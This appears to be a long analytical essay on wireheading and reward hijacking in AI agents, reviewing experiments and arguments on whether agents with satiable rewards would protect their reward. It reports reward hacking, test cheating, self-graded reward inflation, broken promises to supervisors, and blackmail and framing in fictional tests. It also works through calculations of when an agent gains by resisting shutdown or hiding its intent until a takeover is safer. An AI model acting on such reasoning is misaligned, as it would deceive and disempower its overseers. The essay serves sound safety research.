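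All of this changes if the interruption would also end the agent. If its owners switch a machine off, it loses its ordinary rewards along with the hijacked one, so each extra drive gives it another reason to prevent the shutdown. People who hope to make a machine safer by giving it other interests would need a way to remove the hijacked reward and leave the rest.

### Does the agent ever have enough protection?

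*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) makes the best-known recent argument for the resource-seizing view. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains it with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and gets it as a reward. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera's view, so it can't tell which of them determines its reward. To find out, it puts a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on the agent works to control what the camera sees.

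The argument has six assumptions, here in plain words:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended, in this case that reward comes from the number on the box.
4. An experiment to separate the two hypotheses would cost it little.
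5. If we can't find even a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough ways to act can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one whenever winning is possible.

The first four lead to the hijacking, and the last two concern whether people could stop what follows. None of them is about satiation, fatigue or hunger. The horizon matters at both stages, since an agent that cares about only the next few steps may decide that even a short experiment is not worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues discuss this short-sightedness, which they call myopia, as one way to avoid the problem, but they have concerns about it.

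Like Bostrom, they expect the agent would never stop protecting its reward. It would always want more energy to guard against asteroids, cosmic rays or interfering people, so it would end up competing with humanity for all the energy on Earth. Cohen says in the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* that the agent would keep building an "ever-more-secure fortress" for its sensors.

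We can test this claim in the model by letting the agent repeat the job, with each further 50 steps of work cutting the remaining risk to a tenth. With γ = 0.999, the first round raises the value of the agent's future from 500 to 823. Once that round is finished, the future is worth 909, and a second round would raise it to 937. Once the second round is finished, the future is worth 990, and a third would lower it to 950, so the agent stops after two rounds. With γ = 0.9999, it stops after four. Discounting therefore limits how much protection even a patient agent builds, as long as it must give up reward to do the work.

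If the reward continues during the work, as it does with the delusion box, this limit disappears. The third round would then add about 8 units for the agent with γ = 0.999, and every later round would add a little more. Only some other loss, such as the energy the work uses up, could make the agent stop.

Even that may not hold the agent back for long. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) consider projects that return more resources than they use, such as building solar panels that eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. They prove that an agent can add such a project to its plan without doing any worse, even if the project is in a part of the universe it doesn't care about. But their agent values only the final state of the universe, so it doesn't matter how long the panels take to return that energy. The delay might well matter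 to an agent that discounts future reward and has to give up reward while it waits.

### When protection is risky

The calculation so far assumes that the safeguard always works and that nobody objects to it. If the attempt might instead lead the owners to switch the agent off as soon as the 50 steps are over, protecting is still the better choice with γ = 0.999 as long as the chance of this is below 39 per cent. With γ = 0.9999, the limit rises to 81 per cent. An agent that values the distant future enough can therefore prefer a single large risk to a continuing risk of only one in a thousand per step.

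Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, gives a fuller account of what an agent might weigh up when people can override it. The gain from resisting, compared with simply complying, is:

gain = q × (loss avoided) − cost of the attempt − p × (extra loss provoked)

Here q is the chance that the attempt works and p is the chance that it provokes an intervention that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If no form of resistance has a positive gain, complying is the agent's best option.

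An agent that removed people would also lose its supply of electricity and spare parts. In the model, an agent with γ = 0.999 has a return of 500, compared with 1,000 if nothing could ever interrupt it. If doing without people would reduce its return by more than the 500 it could gain, removing them would leave it worse off, even if the attempt itself didn't reduce its return and was certain to succeed. Clark expects this restraint to weaken as machines become more capable and need people less.

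Clark also points out that employees and companies face the same kind of choice. They almost never remove the people who have power over them, but they often lobby those people or make themselves indispensable. A machine with a hijacked reward might likewise keep doing useful work so that nobody has a reason to inspect it. The self-limiting and resource-seizing views both describe such a machine poorly, since it is neither idle nor openly hostile.

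Clark's comparison covers a single decision, but an agent can also wait for a better chance. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a machine planning to tamper with its reward would hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over, because people who discovered the tampering might shut it down. That argument counts all reward until the end of time, so waiting seems to lose the machine almost none of it.

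A discounting agent can also benefit from waiting. Suppose the earlier agent with γ = 0.999 now has a 50 per cent chance of being switched off if it makes an attempt. Trying immediately is worth about 411 units, less than the 500 for staying put. But if the chance would fall to 10 per cent after 200 steps, collecting reward until then and trying afterwards is worth about 661. During those 200 steps, the machine would look like a harmless wirehead to anyone watching.

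All these calculations assume that the agent wants future reward. Thorstad objects that a machine may have several goals, some of which, such as respect for people's preferences, could conflict with keeping itself running. Survival may therefore help with one goal without being the best choice overall. This objection doesn't apply to an agent that wants only its hijacked reward, but someone would have to show that a real machine was like that. For example, the AI described earlier that cares about rubbish and bins would have no interest in either option in the model, though it might still resist being switched off because it cares about the rubbish.

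## Do artificial agents stop when they are given satiable rewards?

In the model, temporary satiation helped with protection because the sated agent lost nothing by working on its safeguard. People who want to build machines with satiable goals hope for a different effect. They expect that a machine that can get enough of something will gain little from extreme actions. Experimenters have begun to test whether machines stop once they have enough, mostly with small agents and simple tasks.

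### Machines that should stop eating

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) argues for giving machines set points like those of living things. Pihlakas argues that such goals weaken the incentive for extreme actions because they penalise excess as well as shortage. Adding a second need limits extreme actions further, because extra food can't make up for a lack of water.

Pihlakas built a series of small grid worlds to test whether agents could handle such goals. In one world, the agent scores points for food without limit. In another, it also loses points whenever the food level in its body is too low or too high. DQN, PPO and A2C, three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, each trained for about a million steps. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, had one practice episode to learn from. The table gives average scores on layouts the agents hadn't practised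 on, using the best of three versions of each algorithm.

| Agent | Unlimited food | Food with a set point |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 |
| DQN | 19.88 | −90.68 |
| PPO | 9.46 | −92.28 |
| A2C | 0.62 | −92.29 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 |
| Hand-written rules | 19.90 | 8.20 |

DQN and the language model collected unlimited food almost perfectly, but when given a set point, they did no better than an agent acting at random. The hand-written rules show that the set-point task was possible.

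The low scores don't mean that the agents overate. GPT-4o-mini more likely consumed almost nothing, so it never had enough food or drink. It scored −92.75 when it needed only food and exactly twice that when it needed both. If it had gorged on one of them, the second score probably wouldn't have been exactly double the first, since an agent can't stand on a food tile and a drink tile at once.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the map, so a language model only had to name the amount it would consume at each step. They tested two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in ten runs of 100 steps each. Every unit consumed earned 1 point. If the level in the model's imaginary body was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The level also rose and fell at random.

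With one level to control, both models mostly kept it near the target and consumed nothing when it was too high. With two independent levels, the models often started well but then drove one level far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed more and more until it was adding 325 units in a single step. By then, the level was almost 11,000 units above its target of 100. In that step, the model gained 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for excess. Meanwhile, it kept the other level within a few units of its target.

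The model could read all these penalties, and nothing in the scoring favoured its behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that it may have been continuing the pattern of its recent answers, or defaulting to an assumption that more is better, but they didn't test either explanation. Neither model had been trained on these rewards, and far more capable models have since replaced both. The result is therefore weak evidence about current models, but it shows that an agent can have a satiable reward without behaving as if the reward were satiable.

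### Sure of ten paperclips

Bostrom's objection applies even to an agent that pursues a limited goal perfectly. *Superintelligence 12* summarises a version in which an agent wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still gain by becoming more certain that there are ten. It never does best by stopping, because another count might reveal a mistake that it could still correct.

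Suppose having exactly ten paperclips is worth 1 unit to the agent and any other number is worth nothing. After its first count, there is a 1 per cent chance that the number is wrong, and each round of checking and correction divides that chance by ten. The first round adds 0.009 units, the second 0.0009, and so on. Together, these rounds add at most 0.01 units, but each adds something. If checking has no downside for the agent, it has no reason to stop, and it might build better sensors or more computers to look for mistakes it hasn't thought of.

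One response is to give the agent a planning horizon too short for it to benefit from better sensors and computers. The agent would still make quick checks, though, and it would be bad at any long job its owners wanted done.

A penalty on effort can make the agent stop checking. If each round of checking carries a penalty of 0.0005 units, the agent does two more rounds and stops, because a third would gain only 0.00009. Even if the ten paperclips were worth a million units, it would stop after eight rounds. But the penalty has to cover everything the agent causes to happen, or the agent could avoid it by building a second machine to do the checking. A participant in the reading group who proposed an energy limit noted that it would somehow have to include all activity under the agent's control.

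Another participant suggested letting the agent settle for being 89 to 95 per cent certain. Certainty above the threshold would then be worth nothing, so the agent would have no reason to keep checking. But a plan that covers the Earth in paperclip inspectors would also reach the threshold, and the agent would have no reason to reject it. Designers would also need a rule that makes the agent choose the plan with the least effort or the fewest side effects.

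A threshold also works better for a job that can be completed than for one that continues. An agent that only has to make ten paperclips can finish, whereas one that has to keep ten paperclips in existence must act again whenever somebody threatens to take one. Keeping hijacked reward flowing is more like keeping the paperclips. Suppose the agent needs to be only 95 per cent sure that its supply will last. If it is 99 per cent sure, it has no reason to do more. But if its owners start discussing whether to switch it off, its confidence may drop below 95 per cent, and it would then have reason to act again.

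### Paying a machine that wants a high score

Some language models already do what they predict will earn a high score. In an example from OpenAI, researchers asked a late-training version of a model for a random odd number. Stray text beside the request indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) proposes giving AI models what they want when doing so takes few resources. For example, developers could give a model that wants a high score nearly the top score for almost any answer. They would withhold the score if they caught the model undermining their control, and might add a small bonus for good work so that it kept trying. The paper compares this with hunger. Almost anyone would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so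 stable societies try to give people honest ways to get food.

Developers would find out how large a payment is enough by offering the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most. They would adjust the payment until the model was indifferent between the two. A model that trusted its developers completely would try to seize that thing only if it was more than 99 per cent sure of succeeding. A model that thought there was only a 60 per cent chance that they would pay would try if it was more than about 59 per cent sure of succeeding.

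Under this arrangement, misbehaving could cut off the model's supply of reward, so the model has a reason to cooperate. The proposal suits a model that cares only about its score on the present task. A model that also cared about later scores would have to consider whether the developers would still be providing reward next year, and it might prefer to control its own reward.

A model may also want things other than a satiable reward. Redwood Research describes a model whose motives are 90 per cent easy to satisfy and 10 per cent ambitious. Once the easy ones are satisfied, the model acts on the ambitious ones, although it would still lose its rewards if developers caught it misbehaving. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same objection more generally. A person can have enough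 oxygen and still want to keep improving the world, so adding a satiable want to an insatiable one doesn't make the person satiable overall. The objection doesn't apply to a machine that wants only a satiable reward, but developers would have to show that they had such a machine.

Giving a model its reward up front could also make it less useful. A model that already has its score might give up when its code fails a test for the tenth time. Developers could train it to work harder, but Redwood Research warns that such training might leave it unsatisfied by any reward that is easy to provide, which would resemble drug tolerance.

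Finding out what a model wants may be difficult too. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to choose between a $50 donation to charity, with a small bonus for good work, and a chance of getting whatever cheap thing it most wanted. It generally denied having preferences of its own and reluctantly chose the donation in only one of two attempts.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* proposes giving a model a want that is easy to satisfy. Developers would train the model to want a high score on its current task. Once the model was in use, they would promise it full marks for anything it did that wasn't dangerous. This would work only if the model believed the promise and its wants didn't change during use. Even then, full marks wouldn't stop a trick that had become a reflex, such as ending a program early to avoid failing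 a test.

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports that this method can reduce such tricks in testing even when training has rewarded them. The experiment was small, with 93 training problems and 10 evaluation problems. It measured whether a model cheated on its tasks, not whether a satisfied model would protect its source of satisfaction.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a related approach, which is to train AIs to dislike gambling for resources. Such an AI would prefer a small, certain payment to a slim chance of controlling everything, so a modest payment could persuade it to cooperate or to reveal that it is misaligned. But disliking risk can also strengthen the motive to secure a supply of resources, as it did for the simulated animal that preferred the compartment with steadier food.

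### A button that removes every need

Unlike these experiments, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gave an agent direct control of a satiable reward. It used two small puzzles. In DoorKey, the agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The agent earns up to 1 unit of reward for solving either puzzle, and less the longer it takes.

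Metoyer also gave the agent three needs: to explore, grasp things and open doors. Each starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grows at every step. Seeing a new view slightly reduces the need to explore, while picking up an object or opening a door completely removes the corresponding need. Reward is the fall in drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, and drive here is the sum of the squares of the three needs. Drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so the agent can't gain more than 0.75 units of reward from relief over an episode.

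In some runs, Metoyer turned an action that normally does nothing into a reset button, which sets all three needs to zero. An agent that presses it immediately collects the full 0.75 units, and later presses regain only what it has since lost. Pressing the button is wireheading because it falsifies the information the program uses to calculate the reward.

The agents learned with PPO for two million steps per run. Their needs grew by either 1/160 (slow) or 1/40 (fast) at each step. Metoyer ran DoorKey with and without normalisation, a common training step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience. The table shows in how many runs the agents learned to solve the puzzle reliably.

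| Puzzle | Growth of needs | Normalisation | Solved without the button | Solved with the button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | Slow | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | Slow | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | Fast | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | Fast | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | Slow | Yes | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey as a whole, 71 of 80 runs succeeded without the button and only 2 of 80 with it. In the nine failures without the button, agents repeatedly picked up and dropped objects to relieve their need to grasp. They were exploiting a badly chosen reward, but they did it poorly because their other needs kept growing in the meantime.

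The button also made the satiable reward worse than having none. With slow growth and normalisation, all 20 DoorKey runs succeeded when the agents had needs but no button. Eleven succeeded when the agents had only the reward for solving the puzzle, and only one did when they had both needs and the button.

### Why did the agents fail?

Agents could get more reward by solving the puzzle than by giving up on it. An agent that never solves it can get at most 0.75 units, however it uses the button. Metoyer examined 200 layouts of each puzzle and found that an agent could always get at least 1.46 units, even after discounting, by pressing the button once or twice and finishing the task. The agents in DoorKey that had the button got only about 0.7.

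They didn't behave like Olds's rats either. An agent choosing at random among the seven possible actions would press the button on about 14 per cent of steps. With slow growth, the DoorKey agents typically pressed it on 6 or 10 per cent of steps, depending on normalisation, and with fast growth on 27 or 19 per cent. Their choices were close to random overall. They picked up the key in most episodes but seldom opened the door, and they usually wandered until time had almost run out. Their needs stayed low throughout, with an average drive of 0.02 to 0.04.

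Metoyer suggests, without having tested it, that the agents failed because acting at random already worked fairly well. A random agent would press the button about 91 times in 640 steps, which should be enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the 0.75 units. It would reach the goal only occasionally, and the learning algorithm might fail to pick out that rare reward among the many small rewards for relief. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with the button, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early in training, but very few agents learned to reach it regularly.

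A large enough penalty for pressing the button solved the problem. With slow growth and normalisation, 3 of 20 DoorKey runs succeeded when the penalty was 0.01 units per press, and all 20 did when it was 0.1 or 1. Metoyer had expected only three to succeed at 0.1. At that level, a random agent would lose 9.1 units over its 91 presses, far more than it could earn in an episode, so acting at random would no longer be good enough. At 0.01, it would lose only 0.91 units. The agents could not press the button without the penalty, but a more capable machine that could reset its own needs might be able to cancel the penalty too.

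### Would a satisfied agent defend the button?

Metoyer's agents don't match either view of wireheading. They were useless for solving the puzzle, as the self-limiting view predicts, but they were neither idle nor absorbed in pressing the button. They could still have roughly doubled their reward by finishing the task. PPO adjusts an agent's habits through trial and error, without building a model of the world to plan with. A good planner would have pressed the button once or twice and solved the puzzle.

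The agents didn't seize anything either, but nothing threatened the button, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have defended it.

A planner might have good reason to protect the button. An agent can gain at most 0.75 from relief, but it can lose more than that, because each need can grow to 1 and drive can reach 3. Suppose an agent with no needs loses the button and has no other source of relief. With fast growth, its needs reach their maximum in 40 steps, and it loses about 2.3 units with a discount factor of 0.99. The earlier agent, which received 1 unit at every step forever, could lose 100 units, so making a reward satiable can greatly reduce the value of protecting it. But 2.3 units is still more than twice what the agent could earn by solving the puzzle.

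An experimenter could test this in a longer puzzle by making the button fail partway through unless the agent first turned a switch in another room. The agents would need to be able to plan and to know in advance what the switch did. If they went to the switch before working on the puzzle, a satiable reward would not have stopped them from securing their supply of reward.

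## Which limits do artificial agents have of their own?

Software has no needs by default, so Metoyer had to build them into an agent. It does have other limits, which come from how people train it and what they let it use. Some of these make an agent less likely to protect a hijacked reward. Others hold only while people enforce them, and a capable agent might try to get around them.

### When reward stops counting

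Developers usually divide training into episodes, each covering one attempt at a task. When a language model learns to fix software, for example, an automatic grader typically runs tests at the end and gives a single score. Nothing that happens afterwards changes that score, so training never directly rewards the model for protecting its supply of reward after the episode ends.

The same arrangement can favour protection within an episode. Suppose a task takes 600 steps, the agent has 1,000 steps to finish it, and finishing earns 1 unit of reward no matter when it happens. A power failure has a 10 per cent chance of ending the run too early. The agent can spend up to 400 steps preventing the failure without losing any reward, and doing so gains it 0.1 units on average. Unlike the discounting agents in the earlier model, it doesn't have to give up reward while it builds a safeguard.

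An episode boundary, like a discount factor, limits the outcomes that training rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will pursue only outcomes within the episode.

Most deployed language models receive no reward. *Two notions of a goal* explains that an agent whose training has ended still acts but no longer learns from reward, whereas a continual learner, such as a person, acts and learns at the same time. A model that receives no reward has no reward register (the place in memory that holds its current reward) to overwrite.

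A model may still have learned to aim for a high score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, argue that when no grader is present, the approval such a model seeks is undefined, so nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers want. It might become aimless or act on a wrong guess about who is scoring it.

### How far ahead agents look and how long they work

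Computing power limits how far ahead an artificial agent can plan, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. An agent with five possible actions can choose among 15,625 sequences of six actions and about 244 million sequences of twelve. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built small agents that plan by simulating possible futures. In one comparison, the agents had a discount factor of 0.99, so rewards about 100 steps away should have affected their choices, but they searched only six steps ahead. An agent like this can overlook a power failure 50 steps away, even though its discount factor gives weight to rewards that distant.

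Language models can avoid some of this by planning in larger steps, since a phrase such as "install a backup battery" can stand for thousands of small actions. They can also carry out much longer jobs than they could a few years ago. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by the time a human expert needs. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, and the figures had been doubling roughly every 129 days.

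If that pace continued, the best models of December 2026 could manage tasks of more than 50 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and several newer models have no figure. Some of the successes are also tricks, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16 per cent of the apparently successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours.

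These figures measure how difficult a task is. Agents typically finish several times faster than people do, and METR limits the time and computing available for each run. The figures also don't show how far ahead an agent plans, because an agent may be able to do two days' work without caring about anything afterward. They are relevant to whether an agent could protect its reward if it wanted to. Setting up a backup on another computer might take an expert an afternoon, so the length of the job no longer rules it out.

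Memory is another limit. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it keeps nothing from one session to the next unless its developers give it memory. To protect its supply of reward over several weeks, it would probably have to write its plan in files that its owners could read. This makes a long secret project risky, though a model that can save notes can still pick up where it left off.

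Owners also limit how much computing an agent can use. When the agent reaches that limit, it stops, even if it could gain more by continuing. People can raise the limit, and an agent with enough access might raise it without asking, whereas a rat has no similar way to remove its need for sleep.

### Habits of stopping

Language models learn to end an answer when it seems complete, and agents learn to hand back their work when the task seems finished. They may stop only because training rewarded stopping at such points, so this behavior can resemble satiation without any fall in the value of reward. Developers also train models to follow rules, and a firm enough rule against tampering could keep a model from hijacking its reward or defending it.

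Further training can weaken such rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) taught gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, a constitution of five rules, one of which forbade gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect with new problems whose tests contradicted the instructions, so the model could pass only by cheating.

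On one set of these problems, the same training raised the original model's cheating rate from 3 to 38 per cent. The models that had learned the constitution also learned to cheat, even when the training rewarded them for following it too. They still cheated less than the original model on written tasks that didn't resemble the coding ones, so they kept some of their restraint where the new training hadn't rewarded cheating.

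In a separate experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics. The models with a constitution learned more slowly, but by the end they gave harmful answers about as often as the original model. Before giving a harmful answer, they reasoned 92 per cent of the time that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did so 34 per cent of the time.

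Both experiments show models adopting whatever behaviour earns reward. The models had no access to the source of the reward in either experiment, so they couldn't have protected it.

### A register that takes no effort to fill

A heroin addict has to find money and a dealer, and a rat has to keep pressing a lever. A machine that can write to its own reward register may need to act only once. Bostrom saw this as an advantage of digital minds.

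Aslanides built a simple example in which an agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed reward. Another tile let the agent alter its own sensors so that every later observation came with the largest reward the program could handle, about 10¹⁶. As soon as this second tile was within six steps, the agent went straight to it and stopped looking for the dispenser. From then on every action brought the same reward, and the agent no longer did anything useful.

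The agent pursued reward and ended up much like the idle wirehead that the self-limiting view describes. But the demonstration included no threat to the altered sensors, so the agent had no reason to guard them.

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, gave two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, similarly easy access. The models judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds under one of three conditions:

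- **Control:** an outside measure of the answer's quality set the reward.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but the outside measure still set the reward.
- **Selfgrade:** the model's grade was its reward.

When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1, while the measured quality stayed at about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded the measured quality by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the gap was ordinary overconfidence. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grades that set the reward were only about 0.20 too high. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got about three-quarters of the answers right, so a model can inflate its own reward and still do its task.

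Africa and Ting also prove that this kind of hijacking yields more reward than honest work at any discount factor. Suppose an agent can award itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step, and honest work earns at most 0.2. Whatever the agent does now, it can award itself the maximum from the next step onwards, so honest work can't improve its future reward. Hijacking immediately therefore gives it at least 0.8 more than working honestly. This means an agent doesn't need foresight to hijack a reward that is already within reach, although it does need foresight to protect one.

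The experiment demonstrates reward hijacking, but it is weaker evidence that the models wanted reward. Training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score, so a simple habit of writing high grades would produce the same results. Nobody tried to stop the models from grading themselves, so we don't know whether they would have resisted.

A constant reward also tends to stop learning, as the earlier examples of reward normalisation showed. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that a model stopped changing once all its answers earned the same reward. A constant reward won't help a clumsy model learn to guard its supply, but it won't make a capable model less capable either.

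### What a full register depends on

A machine's reward register stays full only if the hardware works, the electricity stays on and nobody resets it, but a machine has some advantages over an animal in protecting its supply of reward. It can watch for threats day and night, and its designers can give it a planning horizon far longer than the few hundred steps at which protection became worthwhile in the earlier model.

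An artificial agent may be able to copy itself, which protects it well against accidents. If three computers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, the chance that all three fail that month is one in a million. Copies give less protection against people, who may decide to switch off every copy for the same reason. A large model also needs powerful chips to run, and somebody may notice that they are in use.

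If an agent cares only about its own reward register, an exact copy of it would care only about the copy's register. The copy would therefore have little reason to stand guard while the original enjoys the reward. The original would have to give its guard a different goal, or make the guard's reward depend on the original's.

### Do trained agents want reward?

These advantages lead an agent to seize control only if it wants its reward to continue. Some researchers doubt that training with rewards produces such agents, including the AI researcher Alex Turner in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. For example, a person would be a reward optimiser if they would give up pizza to have only the reward that usually comes with eating it.

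Turner argues that reward during training strengthens the thoughts and habits that came before it, so the AI described earlier might care about rubbish and bins but not about the reward button.

The argument depends on the order of events, because if the AI hit the button by accident early in training, the reward would strengthen button-pressing. Something similar happened in an experiment by Africa and Ting, in which high grades were available from the first round. Turner also limits the argument to trial-and-error methods such as PPO, the method used to train Metoyer's agents.

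Steven Byrnes, who told the two stories about a wireheading AGI, has in mind an agent that makes plans and never stops learning, like the brain-like AI with a button on the wall. If this agent came to want red buttons in general, it would press some other red buttons, get no reward and find them disappointing. Byrnes expects that after a few such corrections, it would want people to press the real button.

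Byrnes partly agrees with Turner, because he doesn't think this agent would necessarily want the reward signal itself. It might know that a wire runs from the button through the wall and still not want to short-circuit it. If it did short-circuit the wire, it would want to do so again.

If Turner is right, an idle wirehead is as unlikely as one that seizes power to protect its register. Byrnes's agent has a motive to seize the button even while it leaves the wire alone and so isn't a wirehead. An agent that wants somebody to press a button can't satisfy itself merely by changing a number, so Byrnes's reply weakens the resource-seizing view less than it weakens the self-limiting view.

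Højmark and colleagues tested how far language models pursue what they think their grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what, and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a coding task.

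The models came from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it had learned about the grader.

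Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's belief about the grader changed a harmless choice between two ways of writing code. The belief shifted gpt-oss-120b's choices by 33 percentage points before the model learned to cheat on tests, and by 86 points afterward. For Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 points to 15.

This is good evidence that some language models pursue what they expect a grader to reward, which counts against a sweeping version of Turner's claim. It doesn't establish that they pursue reward for its own sake. A model might seek a high score to avoid retraining that would change its other goals, and the test can't distinguish the two motives. The o3 results also come from a single training run. Some versions of o3 searched for or read the grading program in up to a third of samples on some tests, but doing so does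 nothing to protect the source of the reward.

### From cheating to interfering with oversight

A model might protect its reward by interfering with people who could take it away. Jose and Stastny examined whether learning to cheat leads to such interference. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and told it about ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it was soon doing so almost every time.

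The researchers then put the models in fictional situations. In one, a company was about to install a system that could detect misaligned AI, and the model had information it could use as blackmail to prevent this. In another, the model could increase its own influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. An automated auditor tested the models in 101 other kinds of situation, several of which involved shutdown or self-preservation. Misbehaviour across all these tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat.

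The rise probably did not come from a new desire to protect reward. When Jose and Stastny told a model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it still learned to cheat, but afterwards it misbehaved about as little as models that had never cheated. Models that cheated without being told this had earned reward in the same way, so a desire to protect it should have appeared in both groups. The researchers think that models already associate cheating with bad behaviour in general, and that learning one can bring out the other. The study therefore shows that models sometimes interfered with oversight, but not that they pursued reward in the fictional situations or protected its source.

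Other experiments have found a weaker link. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters at the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, their models cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some cases. Some interfered with the monitoring system or framed the colleague, but the results varied between models and runs of the same model. Again, the models had no supply of reward to lose in these situations.

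Evidence that models resist shutdown is also hard to interpret. Thorstad argues that the existing experiments are too limited to support broad conclusions, and that we shouldn't be surprised if a model told to finish a task avoids a shutdown that would interrupt it. To test whether a model would protect a source of reward, experimenters would have to let it finish its task, leave it with a reward that continued only while it was running, and then threaten to switch it off.
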